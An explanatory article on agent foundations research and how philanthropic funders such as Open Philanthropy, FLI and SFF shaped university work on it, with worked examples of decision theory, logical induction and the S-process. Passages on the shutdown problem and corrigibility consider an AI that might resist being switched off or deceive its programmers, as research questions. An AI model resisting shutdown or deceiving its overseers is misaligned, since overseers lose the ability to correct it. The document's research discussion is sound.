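# How philanthropic grants shaped university research related to agent foundations

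## What counts as agent foundations research at a university?

Agent foundations is research that seeks a principled mathematical account of how an agent should reason and decide, including when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, outside academia, whose staff feared that AI systems more capable than people would pursue goals at odds with human interests. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's list of problems. Over the following decade, groups at the University of California, Berkeley, at Carnegie Mellon and at Oxford worked on some questions on or near that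 list but not others, often with money from philanthropists who shared the fear. The money may have gone to problems on which academics could already make progress, or it may have given them the means to make progress. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some idea of what was on the list, how university work differed from it, and how the money arrived.

### The agenda and its four parts

Soares and Fallenstein saw three challenges in building a safe system more capable than people: making an agent that reliably pursues its goals, giving it beneficial goals, and making it accept correction when its programmers have made mistakes. They called the first "highly reliable agent design" and devoted four of their six research topics to it, because they thought it offered the most questions people could start on immediately.

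MIRI used chess to explain the kind of answer it wanted. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. Claude Shannon answered this objection in 1950 by describing the game as a search through a tree of moves and replies, even though no machine could search the whole tree. MIRI wanted a similar description of reasoning in general, with practical approximations to come later. Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the aim in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* as a "complete, principled, and theoretically satisfying" account of reasoning and decision-making.

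Induction, the agenda's starting point, means predicting what comes next from what has come before. A robot that forecasts events on a factory floor must also forecast itself, since its own motors and circuits are on the floor. The standard ideal predictor, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, leaves out this self-prediction. It receives one bit at a time from an outside source, considers every computer program that could have produced the bits so far, and favours the shorter programs. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of the idea to agents that also act, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each further bit halves the weight. AIXI considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments can contain it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the gap with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees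 only through the screen, touches only through the controller, and can hold entirely in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, is smaller than that world, and is made of the same stuff. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, and MIRI's researchers wanted an equally good theory of agents like Emmy.

Decision theory studies which of the available actions is best. For an agent like Emmy, difficulties arise when the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so leads the agent to defect, even though the copy must make the same move. Soares and Fallenstein called for a theory that accounts for this logical link. They noted that the link becomes less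 clear even if the opponent only differs by running the same algorithm in another programming language, or by behaving the same way only 98% of the time.

An agent that knows its own program can fail at even simpler choices. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If it is certain that it will not take the ten, the probability of a good outcome given that it takes the ten is P(good and ten) / P(ten) = 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can also fail. Suppose it searches for proofs about what each choice yields, and takes the five if it can prove that the five yields more. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true because the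 agent gets 5, and the second half would be true because logic counts a conditional as true when its "if" clause is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's formal system can prove this. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the smaller bill.

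Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. An engineer with the full blueprint of a Rube Goldberg machine may still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that anyone who knows the blueprint also knows the chute. The main advance came from MIRI itself. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) described an algorithm that prices mathematical statements like stocks while a slow process proves more and more theorems. Its defining property is that no trader with bounded risk and an efficient strategy can make unlimited profit at those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical because it wastes computing resources and many of its guarantees hold only in the limit.

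The remaining part concerns reasoning about more powerful successors, which MIRI called Vingean reflection after the writer Vernor Vinge. A program that writes its own replacement needs a reason to trust it without predicting its every move, because a replacement whose every move it could predict would be no smarter than the original. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits the use of formal proof, which seems the natural basis for this trust. The theorem says that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on such a system cannot use it to certify a successor that reasons the same way.

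Demski and Garrabrant later reorganized these topics under the name embedded agency. They kept decision theory, grouped induction and logical uncertainty under world-models, and expanded the work on successors into "robust delegation", which also covered learning human values and corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. They added the problem of parts of an agent working against the whole. A count of papers based on the 2019 classification would therefore include work on whether an AI system would allow a shutdown, which was outside the core in 2014.

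Soares and Fallenstein also chose the problems on the original list deliberately, looking for ones that were tractable, uncrowded, useful for safety in particular, and dangerous to hand over to AI systems. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because a lively community was already studying it. Some of the distance between the agenda and universities in 2014 was therefore deliberate, and it does not by itself show that academics had looked at the problems and found them hopeless. Soares and Fallenstein used "tractable" to mean concrete and open to immediate progress. A university researcher seeking grants needs a problem on which a competent person can expect publishable progress within a few years, which depends partly on whether some journal or conference has referees who can recognise progress.

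Such referees were scarce for the core agenda. Rice and Manheim (2022) observe in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* that the agenda's topics overlap with philosophy, mathematics and computer science, but that no discipline had embraced or fully evaluated the work. Their clearest example is decision theory, where academic philosophers mostly compare the two established theories, causal and evidential decision theory, while MIRI's researchers worked almost entirely on a new theory of their own.

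### Adjacent research

Adjacent research is university work on a question that agent foundations also asks, done with the methods of an established field such as game theory, causal modelling or philosophy. Its main kinds are these:

- Uncertainty about human preferences: a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).
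- Games between programs: each player submits a program that can read the opponent's code, which allows commitments such as "cooperate if and only if I can verify that you will cooperate", in the words of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).
- Causal models of incentives: a diagram of what influences what reveals which variables an agent has reason to control, though, as *Agent Incentives* (2021) concedes, it does not reveal how strong one incentive is beside another.
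- Bounded rationality: a theory of good decisions for agents that cannot work everything out, such as one that bets on digits of pi, the example in Oesterheld and Demski's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023).
- Philosophical work on shutdown and expected utility: whether a capable agent would let people switch it off, and whether rationality requires an agent to maximise the probability-weighted average value of outcomes.

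Adjacent research differs from agent foundations proper mostly in its starting point. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) describes the core activity as trying to understand a real phenomenon almost purely through mathematics, before anyone has settled which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair plans no experiments and cannot see what an experiment would add. Adjacent researchers start with objects their colleagues already accept, such as a game, a causal graph, or an ordering of preferences, and ask new questions about them.

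In practice, the boundary of agent foundations is unclear, as research on games between programs shows. The oldest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only with an exact copy of itself; *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds it in four works published between 1984 and 2004. Such a program refuses to cooperate with a rival that behaves identically but formats its code differently. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász and colleagues (2014) worked on a better program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of Löb's theorem, which is also behind the five-dollar mistake: a proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate, the formal system can prove this, and so the proof exists. The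 project began at a MIRI workshop in April 2013, which makes the paper agent foundations by origin, but its subject is game theory, and a grant from the US National Science Foundation partly supported one of its authors.

Later papers took the subject in more conventional directions. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run the opponent's code instead of searching for proofs about it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) turns the FairBot argument into an open problem for mathematicians with no background in AI safety: if a proof of the theorem's hypothesis takes k symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of its conclusion require? The answer would determine how long two FairBots must be allowed to search before they cooperate. A logician could start on this problem right away and would know when it was solved,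 unlike the question "what is a logical counterfactual?"

The shutdown problem moved into philosophy in a similar way. MIRI's researchers wanted an agent that tolerates correction, does not deceive its programmers, repairs its own safety measures and stays correctable as it develops. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares that list with a narrower version from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and Fallenstein had already proposed almost exactly this button as a toy problem in 2014, which means that much of the narrower question also came from MIRI. Thornley added axioms about preference, derived theorems and gave the problem an academic setting.

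Other philosophical work began as disagreement. Writers on AI safety often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent must either act as though it maximises expected utility or follow a strategy worse than another available to it. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replied that no such theorems exist. The dispute then became part of an older one about money pumps, sequences of trades that are certain to leave an agent poorer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts that Johan Gustafsson used a money pump to argue that a rational agent must be able to rank any two options, and that Petersen answered with a rule for choosing that protects agents who cannot. Such criticism counts as adjacent research as much as support does, because the definition depends on a work's question and method, not its conclusion.

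A conference's location is a poor guide to what counts as agent foundations research at a university. Carnegie Mellon was the venue for agent foundations conferences in March 2025 and March 2026, but that does not make its own staff agent foundations researchers. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* lists topics ranging from updateless decision theory, which originated outside universities, to ordinary game theory. Iliad expected about 35 people at the 2026 conference, according to its notice, *Announcing*. Authorship can also mislead, since Oesterheld wrote the bounded rationality paper from Carnegie Mellon's computer science department with Demski, whose *Embedded Agency* came out of MIRI.

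Both kinds of work are small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 620 people in technical AI safety worldwide, and lists MIRI under agent foundations with ten staff and 2024 as its closing year. Funding for the two kinds of work does look different. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the entry for agent foundations lists eight researchers and no funder. The entry for the theory of several interacting AI systems, which includes Oesterheld and Conitzer, lists four funders and an estimated ten full-time staff. This contrast is only a hint about where money went, because volunteers built the directory and a blank may only mean that nobody filled it in.

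### How a university group gets its money

Philanthropic money reaches a university group in four main ways, and they differ in who picks the problem.

Core support pays for a whole centre, including salaries, doctoral students, visitors and administration, often for several years. The director decides how to spend the money within a broad mission, so the funder influences the work mainly by choosing the director. A doctoral student at the centre may have much less freedom than the director.

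A project grant pays for a described piece of work with a budget and an end date, so the problem is fixed before the money arrives. Funders often find such projects through a call for proposals, a public invitation to apply on topics they have named. One such topic, described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Science of Agent Networks*, is how the properties of individual AI agents add up to the behaviour of a whole population, including cases where a group acts like a single agent with its own goals. Applicants choose a problem within the topic, but this may constrain them less than it seems to, since academics are practised at using a funder's vocabulary to describe work they have already started.

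A fellowship pays one person, usually a student or a recent doctoral graduate. The Center for AI Safety is an American nonprofit that has funded philosophers. Its page *Elliott Thornley* describes a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford who works on "coherence and corrigibility", and lists a paper on each topic. Fellows generally choose their own problems from day to day, but the funder influences the research earlier by selecting people whose stated interests it likes.

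The last route is a gift through a nonprofit, which passes the money to the university or spends it on the group's behalf, for instance on a programmer's salary or a workshop. Gifts tend to carry few conditions, and the group's leader still chooses the problem. They are also harder to trace, because the donor's records may name only the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's accounts may list a salary without the research it supported.

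A paper funded by core support or a gift is therefore weak evidence that the funder wanted that paper. A project grant is better evidence of what the funder wanted, but weaker evidence of what the researcher would have done without the grant.

### Three hypotheses and four tests

One hypothesis is that funders gave grants for problems that were already tractable. Academics could already publish on preference learning or program games, and funders saw good people working on these topics and supported them. On this view, other parts of the agenda stayed neglected because they were too hard or too ill-defined for anyone to fund at a university.

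Another explanation is that grants made problems tractable. They paid for the time, meetings and trained students that turned vague questions into ones with definitions, first theorems and readers. If so, the neglected parts of the agenda might also have become publishable had someone funded the same groundwork.

The third, more modest hypothesis is that grants expanded some of the interests professors already had, by letting some of them hire, and left others as they were. A topic's difficulty would then explain little about whether it grew, because an equally tractable related topic could stay small if no professor liked it or no funder knew the professor who did.

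Four tests help to choose between them, and each hypothesis leads one to expect something different.

| Test | Money followed tractable problems | Money made problems tractable | Money enlarged some interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the topic predate the grant? | Yes, with a steady run of papers | Only in scattered ancestors; the working definitions come later | Yes, in the recipient's own earlier work |
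| What did the grant document specify? | More work on a topic with known methods | An unsettled question, with time or training to frame it | A person or a centre, with no problem named |
| What did comparable groups do without the money? | Published on the topic at a similar rate | Stayed away, or arrived after the funded group's first papers | Published on it, but grew more slowly |
| What happened when the money ended? | Work continued on other money | Other groups carried on with the new methods | Work shrank towards its earlier size |

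Topics in this area are hard to date because almost all of them have precursors. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour in 2000. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), Fern and colleagues had earlier introduced assistance games, the setting of Hadfield-Menell's paper, as "hidden-goal MDPs". Those dates favour the view that grants went to problems that were already tractable, but a topic's age doesn't prove its tractability. The study of probabilities for logical sentences is older than either, going back to 1955, yet MIRI still listed logical uncertainty as an uncrowded problem in 2014. A better sign of tractability is a regular flow of papers shortly before the grant, especially from its recipients.

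Grant documents are the best evidence of what a funder intended, but they include only what the funder was willing to write down. They omit the conversations in which an applicant learned what would please the funder. The applicant may also have suggested the topic that a grant names.

Comparing funded groups with unfunded ones comes closest to an experiment, but it is hard to do. Funders pick groups they expect to do well, so a funded group that publishes more might have done so without the grant. There are also few groups to compare, and a group without a grant from one funder often has one from another, such as the National Science Foundation, which helped fund the FairBot paper.

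The end of a grant is rarely clean enough to be informative. Funders renew grants, students graduate, and a topic can fade because someone has solved it. The table predicts that a topic will survive both where money followed tractable problems and where money made them tractable, so the dates are needed to tell these cases apart. Assistance games are still an active topic ten years after Hadfield-Menell's paper. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods by which a person and an assistant can learn to act well together. The topic's survival would be evidence of academic demand only if the later researchers had worked without the original funders' support.

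## Who pays for it, and how do they decide?

Much of the philanthropic money for agent foundations and adjacent research has come from three people who made their fortunes in technology: Elon Musk, the head of Tesla; Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Other money came from the foundation behind the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools gifts from many donors. These donors mostly leave the choice of projects to someone else, such as a programme officer, a review panel or a group of outside evaluators. When several people judge a project, how they combine their opinions matters a great deal to unusual theory work, which may have one strong supporter and several doubters.

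### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit that Tallinn helped found, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk then gave it $10 million, and FLI invited researchers to compete for about $6 million of that. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, counted about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals, a panel met in late June, and FLI announced 37 winning teams on 1 July. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the awards at about $7 million, but FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists a total of $6.5 million.

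Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff decided that the round had more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), they saw the round as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety, and they wanted the academics who applied to feel that applying had been worth their time. They also thought it was too early to know which research would matter, so they welcomed variety. They named several directions as promising, "with low confidence", including transparency, robustness in unfamiliar settings, calibrated uncertainty and the learning of human values. MIRI's core topics were not among them, although the panel did fund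 a proposal by MIRI's Benja Fallenstein.

The terms of the grants probably influenced what academics proposed. FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and it capped universities' overhead charges at 15%. GiveWell suspected that these limits had driven away some strong proposals from leading institutions. The average budget was about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. A professor could extend an existing project with that sum, but would have struggled to start a new line of research.

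The resulting papers were similarly mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* lists 43 peer-reviewed publications and credits individual grants with particular papers. It lists *Logical Induction* under Fallenstein's grant, along with a paper by Andrew Critch that extends Löb's theorem to programs with limited resources. FairBot needs this extension if it cannot search for proofs forever. Under Stuart Russell's grant, the report lists a method for looking further ahead in a search tree by grouping similar states together. Another grant supported a logic for checking proofs about computer-controlled physical systems, which is a kind of program verification, a field MIRI's agenda had left out.

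Open Philanthropy's staff noticed the same pattern. In a follow-up one and a half years into the projects, they reported growing concern about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. A funder has little reason to exaggerate this problem in a programme it helped to pay for, so the remark is fairly good evidence that some of the money supported researchers' existing interests. But the staff also judged that nine projects were promising and unlikely to have happened without the round, and that four more were particularly likely to help the field grow. Eight other grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and the staff thought those people would probably have pursued similar projects regardless. These were all quick judgements, and the staff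 said they had not evaluated the projects in depth.

The round may also have influenced public funding. According to Open Philanthropy, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of an open letter FLI had published. It says Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in one of the agency's calls. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the contact was related to the grants.

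### The funders that continued

Open Philanthropy became the field's largest funder. Its giving across all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, totalled more than $4 billion by June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving*. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025 to reflect a wider group of donors. That year it raised its total giving by over 50% and directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Further growth may depend on the AI industry itself. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the next wave of money depended on two stock-market listings.

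The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers and had received money from Tallinn. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations while the donors make the grants. A university may submit several applications at once if each comes from a different lab or project. Independent researchers can apply only through a charity that agrees to receive the money for them.

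CAIF started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation now called Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's interests extend well beyond cooperation between AI systems. In autumn 2026, it was working with another funder on a call that offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* describes the call.

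The Long-Term Future Fund has no single founding donor. It is one of several funds that developed around the Centre for Effective Altruism. A small committee decides on applications, many from individuals seeking a salary for a few months of research. The table covers the four sources with an identifiable founding donor.

| Funder | Founding money | Years active | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
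| FLI's 2015 round | $10 million from Musk, plus $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy | Awards in 2015, for up to three years | Completed |
| Open Philanthropy | Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz | AI safety grants since 2015 | Active as Coefficient Giving, with additional donors |
| SFF | About $2 million from Tallinn, through BERI | Since 2019 | Active; $63.64 million expected from its 2026 Main Round |
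| CAIF | $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research | Since 2021 | Its backer is active as Macroscopic Ventures |

### Programme officers and written priorities

At Open Philanthropy, a programme officer investigates a possible grant, consults technical advisers and recommends a decision. In the FLI round, programme officer Howie Lempel reviewed the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Amodei then joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four of them won grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that the ten would not have advanced without his support. Other panel members rejected at least four proposals that Amodei liked.

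This method lets a funder ask an applicant hard questions and change its mind. It also makes the grants depend on which experts the officer trusts. This is a particular problem for a topic with few academic specialists, because most of the available experts will come from neighbouring fields. Open Philanthropy faced this problem in 2016, when it asked outside reviewers to assess MIRI's papers.

CAIF sets out its priorities in calls for proposals, and reviewers judge each application partly by how well it fits them. A recent call from Astralis and Macroscopic uses the same format. It lists the projects the funders want and what they will not support, and describes the applicants they hope for. The first form should take under an hour, and applicants can expect a final decision within eight weeks. Whoever drafts the priorities makes much of the decision before review begins, because a good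 proposal on logical uncertainty, for example, is not eligible under a call about another subject.

Committees can also give doubters more power than enthusiasts. At one time, any member of the Long-Term Future Fund's committee could veto a grant, so a project that one member loved and another thought harmful would fail. SFF's method would probably have funded it.

### The S-process, worked through

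SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". Evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant. This value normally falls as the applicant receives more money, since most groups spend their first dollars on their best ideas. The funder rates the recommenders in a similar way, and those ratings determine how much money each one directs. Software then allocates each recommender's share in small amounts, giving each amount to the applicant where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good. Recommenders talk to one another and revise their estimates during the process, and the funder can adjust the result.

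Suppose two recommenders, Ada and Ben, advise a funder who has $100,000 to give. The applicants are a theory group and a training course. Each recommender rates the value of the first dollar given to each applicant between 0 and 10. The value of each additional dollar then falls in a straight line, reaching zero when the theory group has received $200,000 or the course has received $400,000.

| Value of the next dollar | Ada | Ben | Average |
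|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group, at the start | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Theory group, after $50,000 | 7.5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Course, at the start | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Course, after $100,000 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 5.6 |

If Ada and Ben averaged their values and spent the $100,000 together, they would give it all to the course. Even the last dollar would have an average value of 5.6 there, compared with 5 for the first dollar given to the theory group.

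Under the S-process, a funder who trusts Ada and Ben equally lets each direct $50,000. Ada gives her whole share to the theory group because its value to her never falls below 7.5, while the course's value never exceeds 6. Ben gives his share to the course. The theory group ends up with half the money even though Ben considers it worthless. If the funder trusted Ada less and let her direct only $20,000, the theory group would get $20,000.

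An applicant with a believable plan for spending more also gets more, even when a smaller plan starts with the same excellent idea. Suppose the theory group could use no more than $50,000, so that its value to Ada fell from 10 to zero over that range. After about $22,000, she would start to prefer the course for some of her steps, and the group would finish with roughly $26,000. The advantage of larger plans is awkward for theorists, who may need little beyond a salary.

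In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added a partial counterweight, the "synthetic mean recommender", an artificial participant whose values are the average of everyone else's. If it, Ada and Ben each directed a third of the money in the example, the theory group would receive about $33,000 and the course about $67,000. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* nevertheless states that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund.

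Before recommenders evaluate an application, it normally needs a small advance called a Speculation Grant. Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) chooses the people who can approve these grants. According to SFF, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, so an application that none of these people back will rarely reach the recommenders.

### What the process did with MIRI and PIBBSS

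In 2025 SFF divided its twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six and two specialised tracks of three each, one on freedom and the other on fairness. All twelve could support any eligible application. Two results closely resemble the toy case, one for MIRI and one for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), a nonprofit that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety.

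| 2025 recommendation from | MIRI | PIBBSS |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $46,000 | $12,000 |
| Freedom Track | $1,561,000 | $1,002,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 |
| Synthetic mean recommender | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $1,607,000 | $1,014,000 |

About 97% of MIRI's total and 99% of PIBBSS's came from the Freedom Track, and none came from the average view. This was partly because Tallinn was willing to defer. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but it recommended $13.99 million, nearly as much as the Main Track, which had twice as many people.

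Any or all of the three Freedom Track recommenders may have supported the two groups, so these numbers do not prove that a single enthusiast was responsible. A low figure from the Main Track also does not show that its members disliked the groups. In the S-process, a recommender who sees that a colleague has already funded a project will see less value in giving it another dollar and may spend the money elsewhere. Larks, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that this can make an evaluator's grants look strange, because other people may have funded all of that evaluator's favourites first.

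A conflict-of-interest rule may also explain MIRI's split. Two of the six Main Track recommenders were Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's president and chief executive. In an earlier round, recommenders with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an applicant but could not fund it. If the same rule applied in 2025, a third of the Main Track recommenders could not fund MIRI, which would have lowered the track's figure and perhaps the average. The rule is unlikely to explain the whole split, because PIBBSS shows the same pattern and neither man runs it.

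Both totals were also less certain than they appear. Of MIRI's $1,607,000, $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, which paid out only as MIRI raised an equal amount from other donors by the end of 2025. For PIBBSS the matching portion was $994,000. The software gave a higher evaluation to applicants who accepted such pledges, because the matching condition was meant to bring in outside money. A general grant to MIRI also no longer funded agent foundations, since MIRI had wound down that work in 2024. The Eisenstat Research Program, an agent foundations project that received part of its money through MIRI, drew much broader support, with $251,000 from the Main Track, $195,000 from the Freedom Track and $147,000 from the synthetic mean. The Main Track's recommenders evidently did not reject agent foundations as a subject.

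The 2026 Main Round was far larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had estimated that it would distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but now expects to distribute $63.64 million, with Moskovitz as a second funder beside Tallinn. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, got $82,000 and a matching pledge of $482,000, a little over half its previous total. SFF's list has no 2026 grant for MIRI's own work. The new recommenders may have been less keen on that work, or MIRI may not have applied.

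Moskovitz's arrival made a large difference to at least one theory group. Dovetail, the agent foundations organisation that Altair leads, received $19,000 from Tallinn and $1,000,000 from Moskovitz. The Eisenstat Research Program received $65,000 from Tallinn and $435,000 from Moskovitz. These were recommendations through SFF, and they show that money from the same donor can reach different research when different people evaluate it. They are not evidence that Coefficient Giving's staff had changed their opinion of the subject.

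SFF's yearly change of recommenders is a drawback for university groups. A doctoral student needs support for several years, but SFF warns applicants that past funding does not guarantee another grant. A professor with an unpopular idea may get money from one enthusiastic recommender, then find no such supporter in the next round.

### Overlaps between funders and researchers

The people who evaluate this research often know the people who do it, and some have done both jobs. Critch has more of these connections than most. He was a research fellow at MIRI, then a full-time research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where he still works part-time. He co-founded BERI and volunteers as its president. He also established the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-process. SFF confirms all of these roles and lists logical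 uncertainty and games between programs among his current research interests. BERI, which supplied SFF's first money, received $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from Moskovitz in 2026.

Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he helped FLI run the 2015 round. Fortune (2015) described him as the programme officer overseeing FLI's grants. He was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision to contribute to the round. Dewey later became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and in that role wrote the assessment of MIRI's highly reliable agent design work.

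GiveWell disclosed other ties when it published its account of the FLI grant. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, had become a GiveWell research analyst. Soares, who succeeded him at MIRI, shared a house with two more GiveWell analysts. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, and five had links to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Beckstead had worked.

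Under its later rules, Open Philanthropy expects such ties and tries to manage them. In its summary of the rules, it says that connections with grantees can give staff useful information as well as create conflicts. At least once a year, grant investigators must update a list of relevant relationships, including those with relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors. Lawyers then consult the organisation's leaders and decide which conflicts are serious. Open Philanthropy says it may respond by telling the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant.

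These rules address the clearest danger, that someone rewards a friend, but they do less about shared intellectual taste. A former MIRI researcher with no ties to MIRI might still find its questions more natural than a game theorist would, and could say so without a conflict of interest. Intellectual taste can also count against MIRI, as Dewey's doubts about its approach show.

SFF reveals less about individual judgements. Three of its twelve recommenders in 2025 chose to remain anonymous, which may help them speak freely but prevents outsiders from checking their connections. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant they object to, and SFF marks such grants with an asterisk. In 2026 its sister organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp, began asking a panel of trusted groups for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Four members are publicly named, including CHAI, and five are anonymous.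 According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), the panel consists of groups the corporation had previously worked with or recommended for funding, and their opinions are not binding. Recommenders usually see how many members were for or against a grant, but only the corporation's staff and the funders see what each member said.

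## Why did the largest funder doubt agent foundations?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. After reviewing five pieces of MIRI's work, it gave $500,000, and in the same month it made a far larger grant to start CHAI at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's staff doubted both that MIRI had made much progress and that progress would make AI much safer. These doubts about tractability and usefulness need separate evidence, because a funder can turn down a tractable problem if solving it seems useless.

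### The 2016 review

MIRI chose the five papers or results from its previous 18 months of work, all on highly reliable agent design. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, partly because the money would pay for new hires. Older papers might also have involved Paul Christiano, a former MIRI collaborator who had become an Open Philanthropy technical advisor. Christiano and three other advisors (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) divided up the four written papers, with two advisors on each. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. The staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

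The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation of it, but no outside reviewer saw it. Logical induction later did more than any other result to change Open Philanthropy's mind.

The reviewers mostly found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisors' view by comparing the five results to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have got substantially more done. If they were right, some of the slow progress may have come from MIRI's isolation rather than the problems themselves, and a good doctoral programme might have done better. The sample was also small and over-represented newer staff.

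One clear exception was a paper in which Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar, a major contributor to the proof-checking software HOL, built a way for HOL to reason about a copy of itself. They had in mind a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. To get around the limit that Gödel's theorem puts on such self-approval, they made the program's assumptions adjustable. They assumed a sequence of extremely large infinite sets and showed that whatever the inner copy proves with n of these sets is true as long as n + 1 exist. A program that starts with ten can therefore approve a successor that relies on nine, which can approve one that relies on eight, and so on until none are left.

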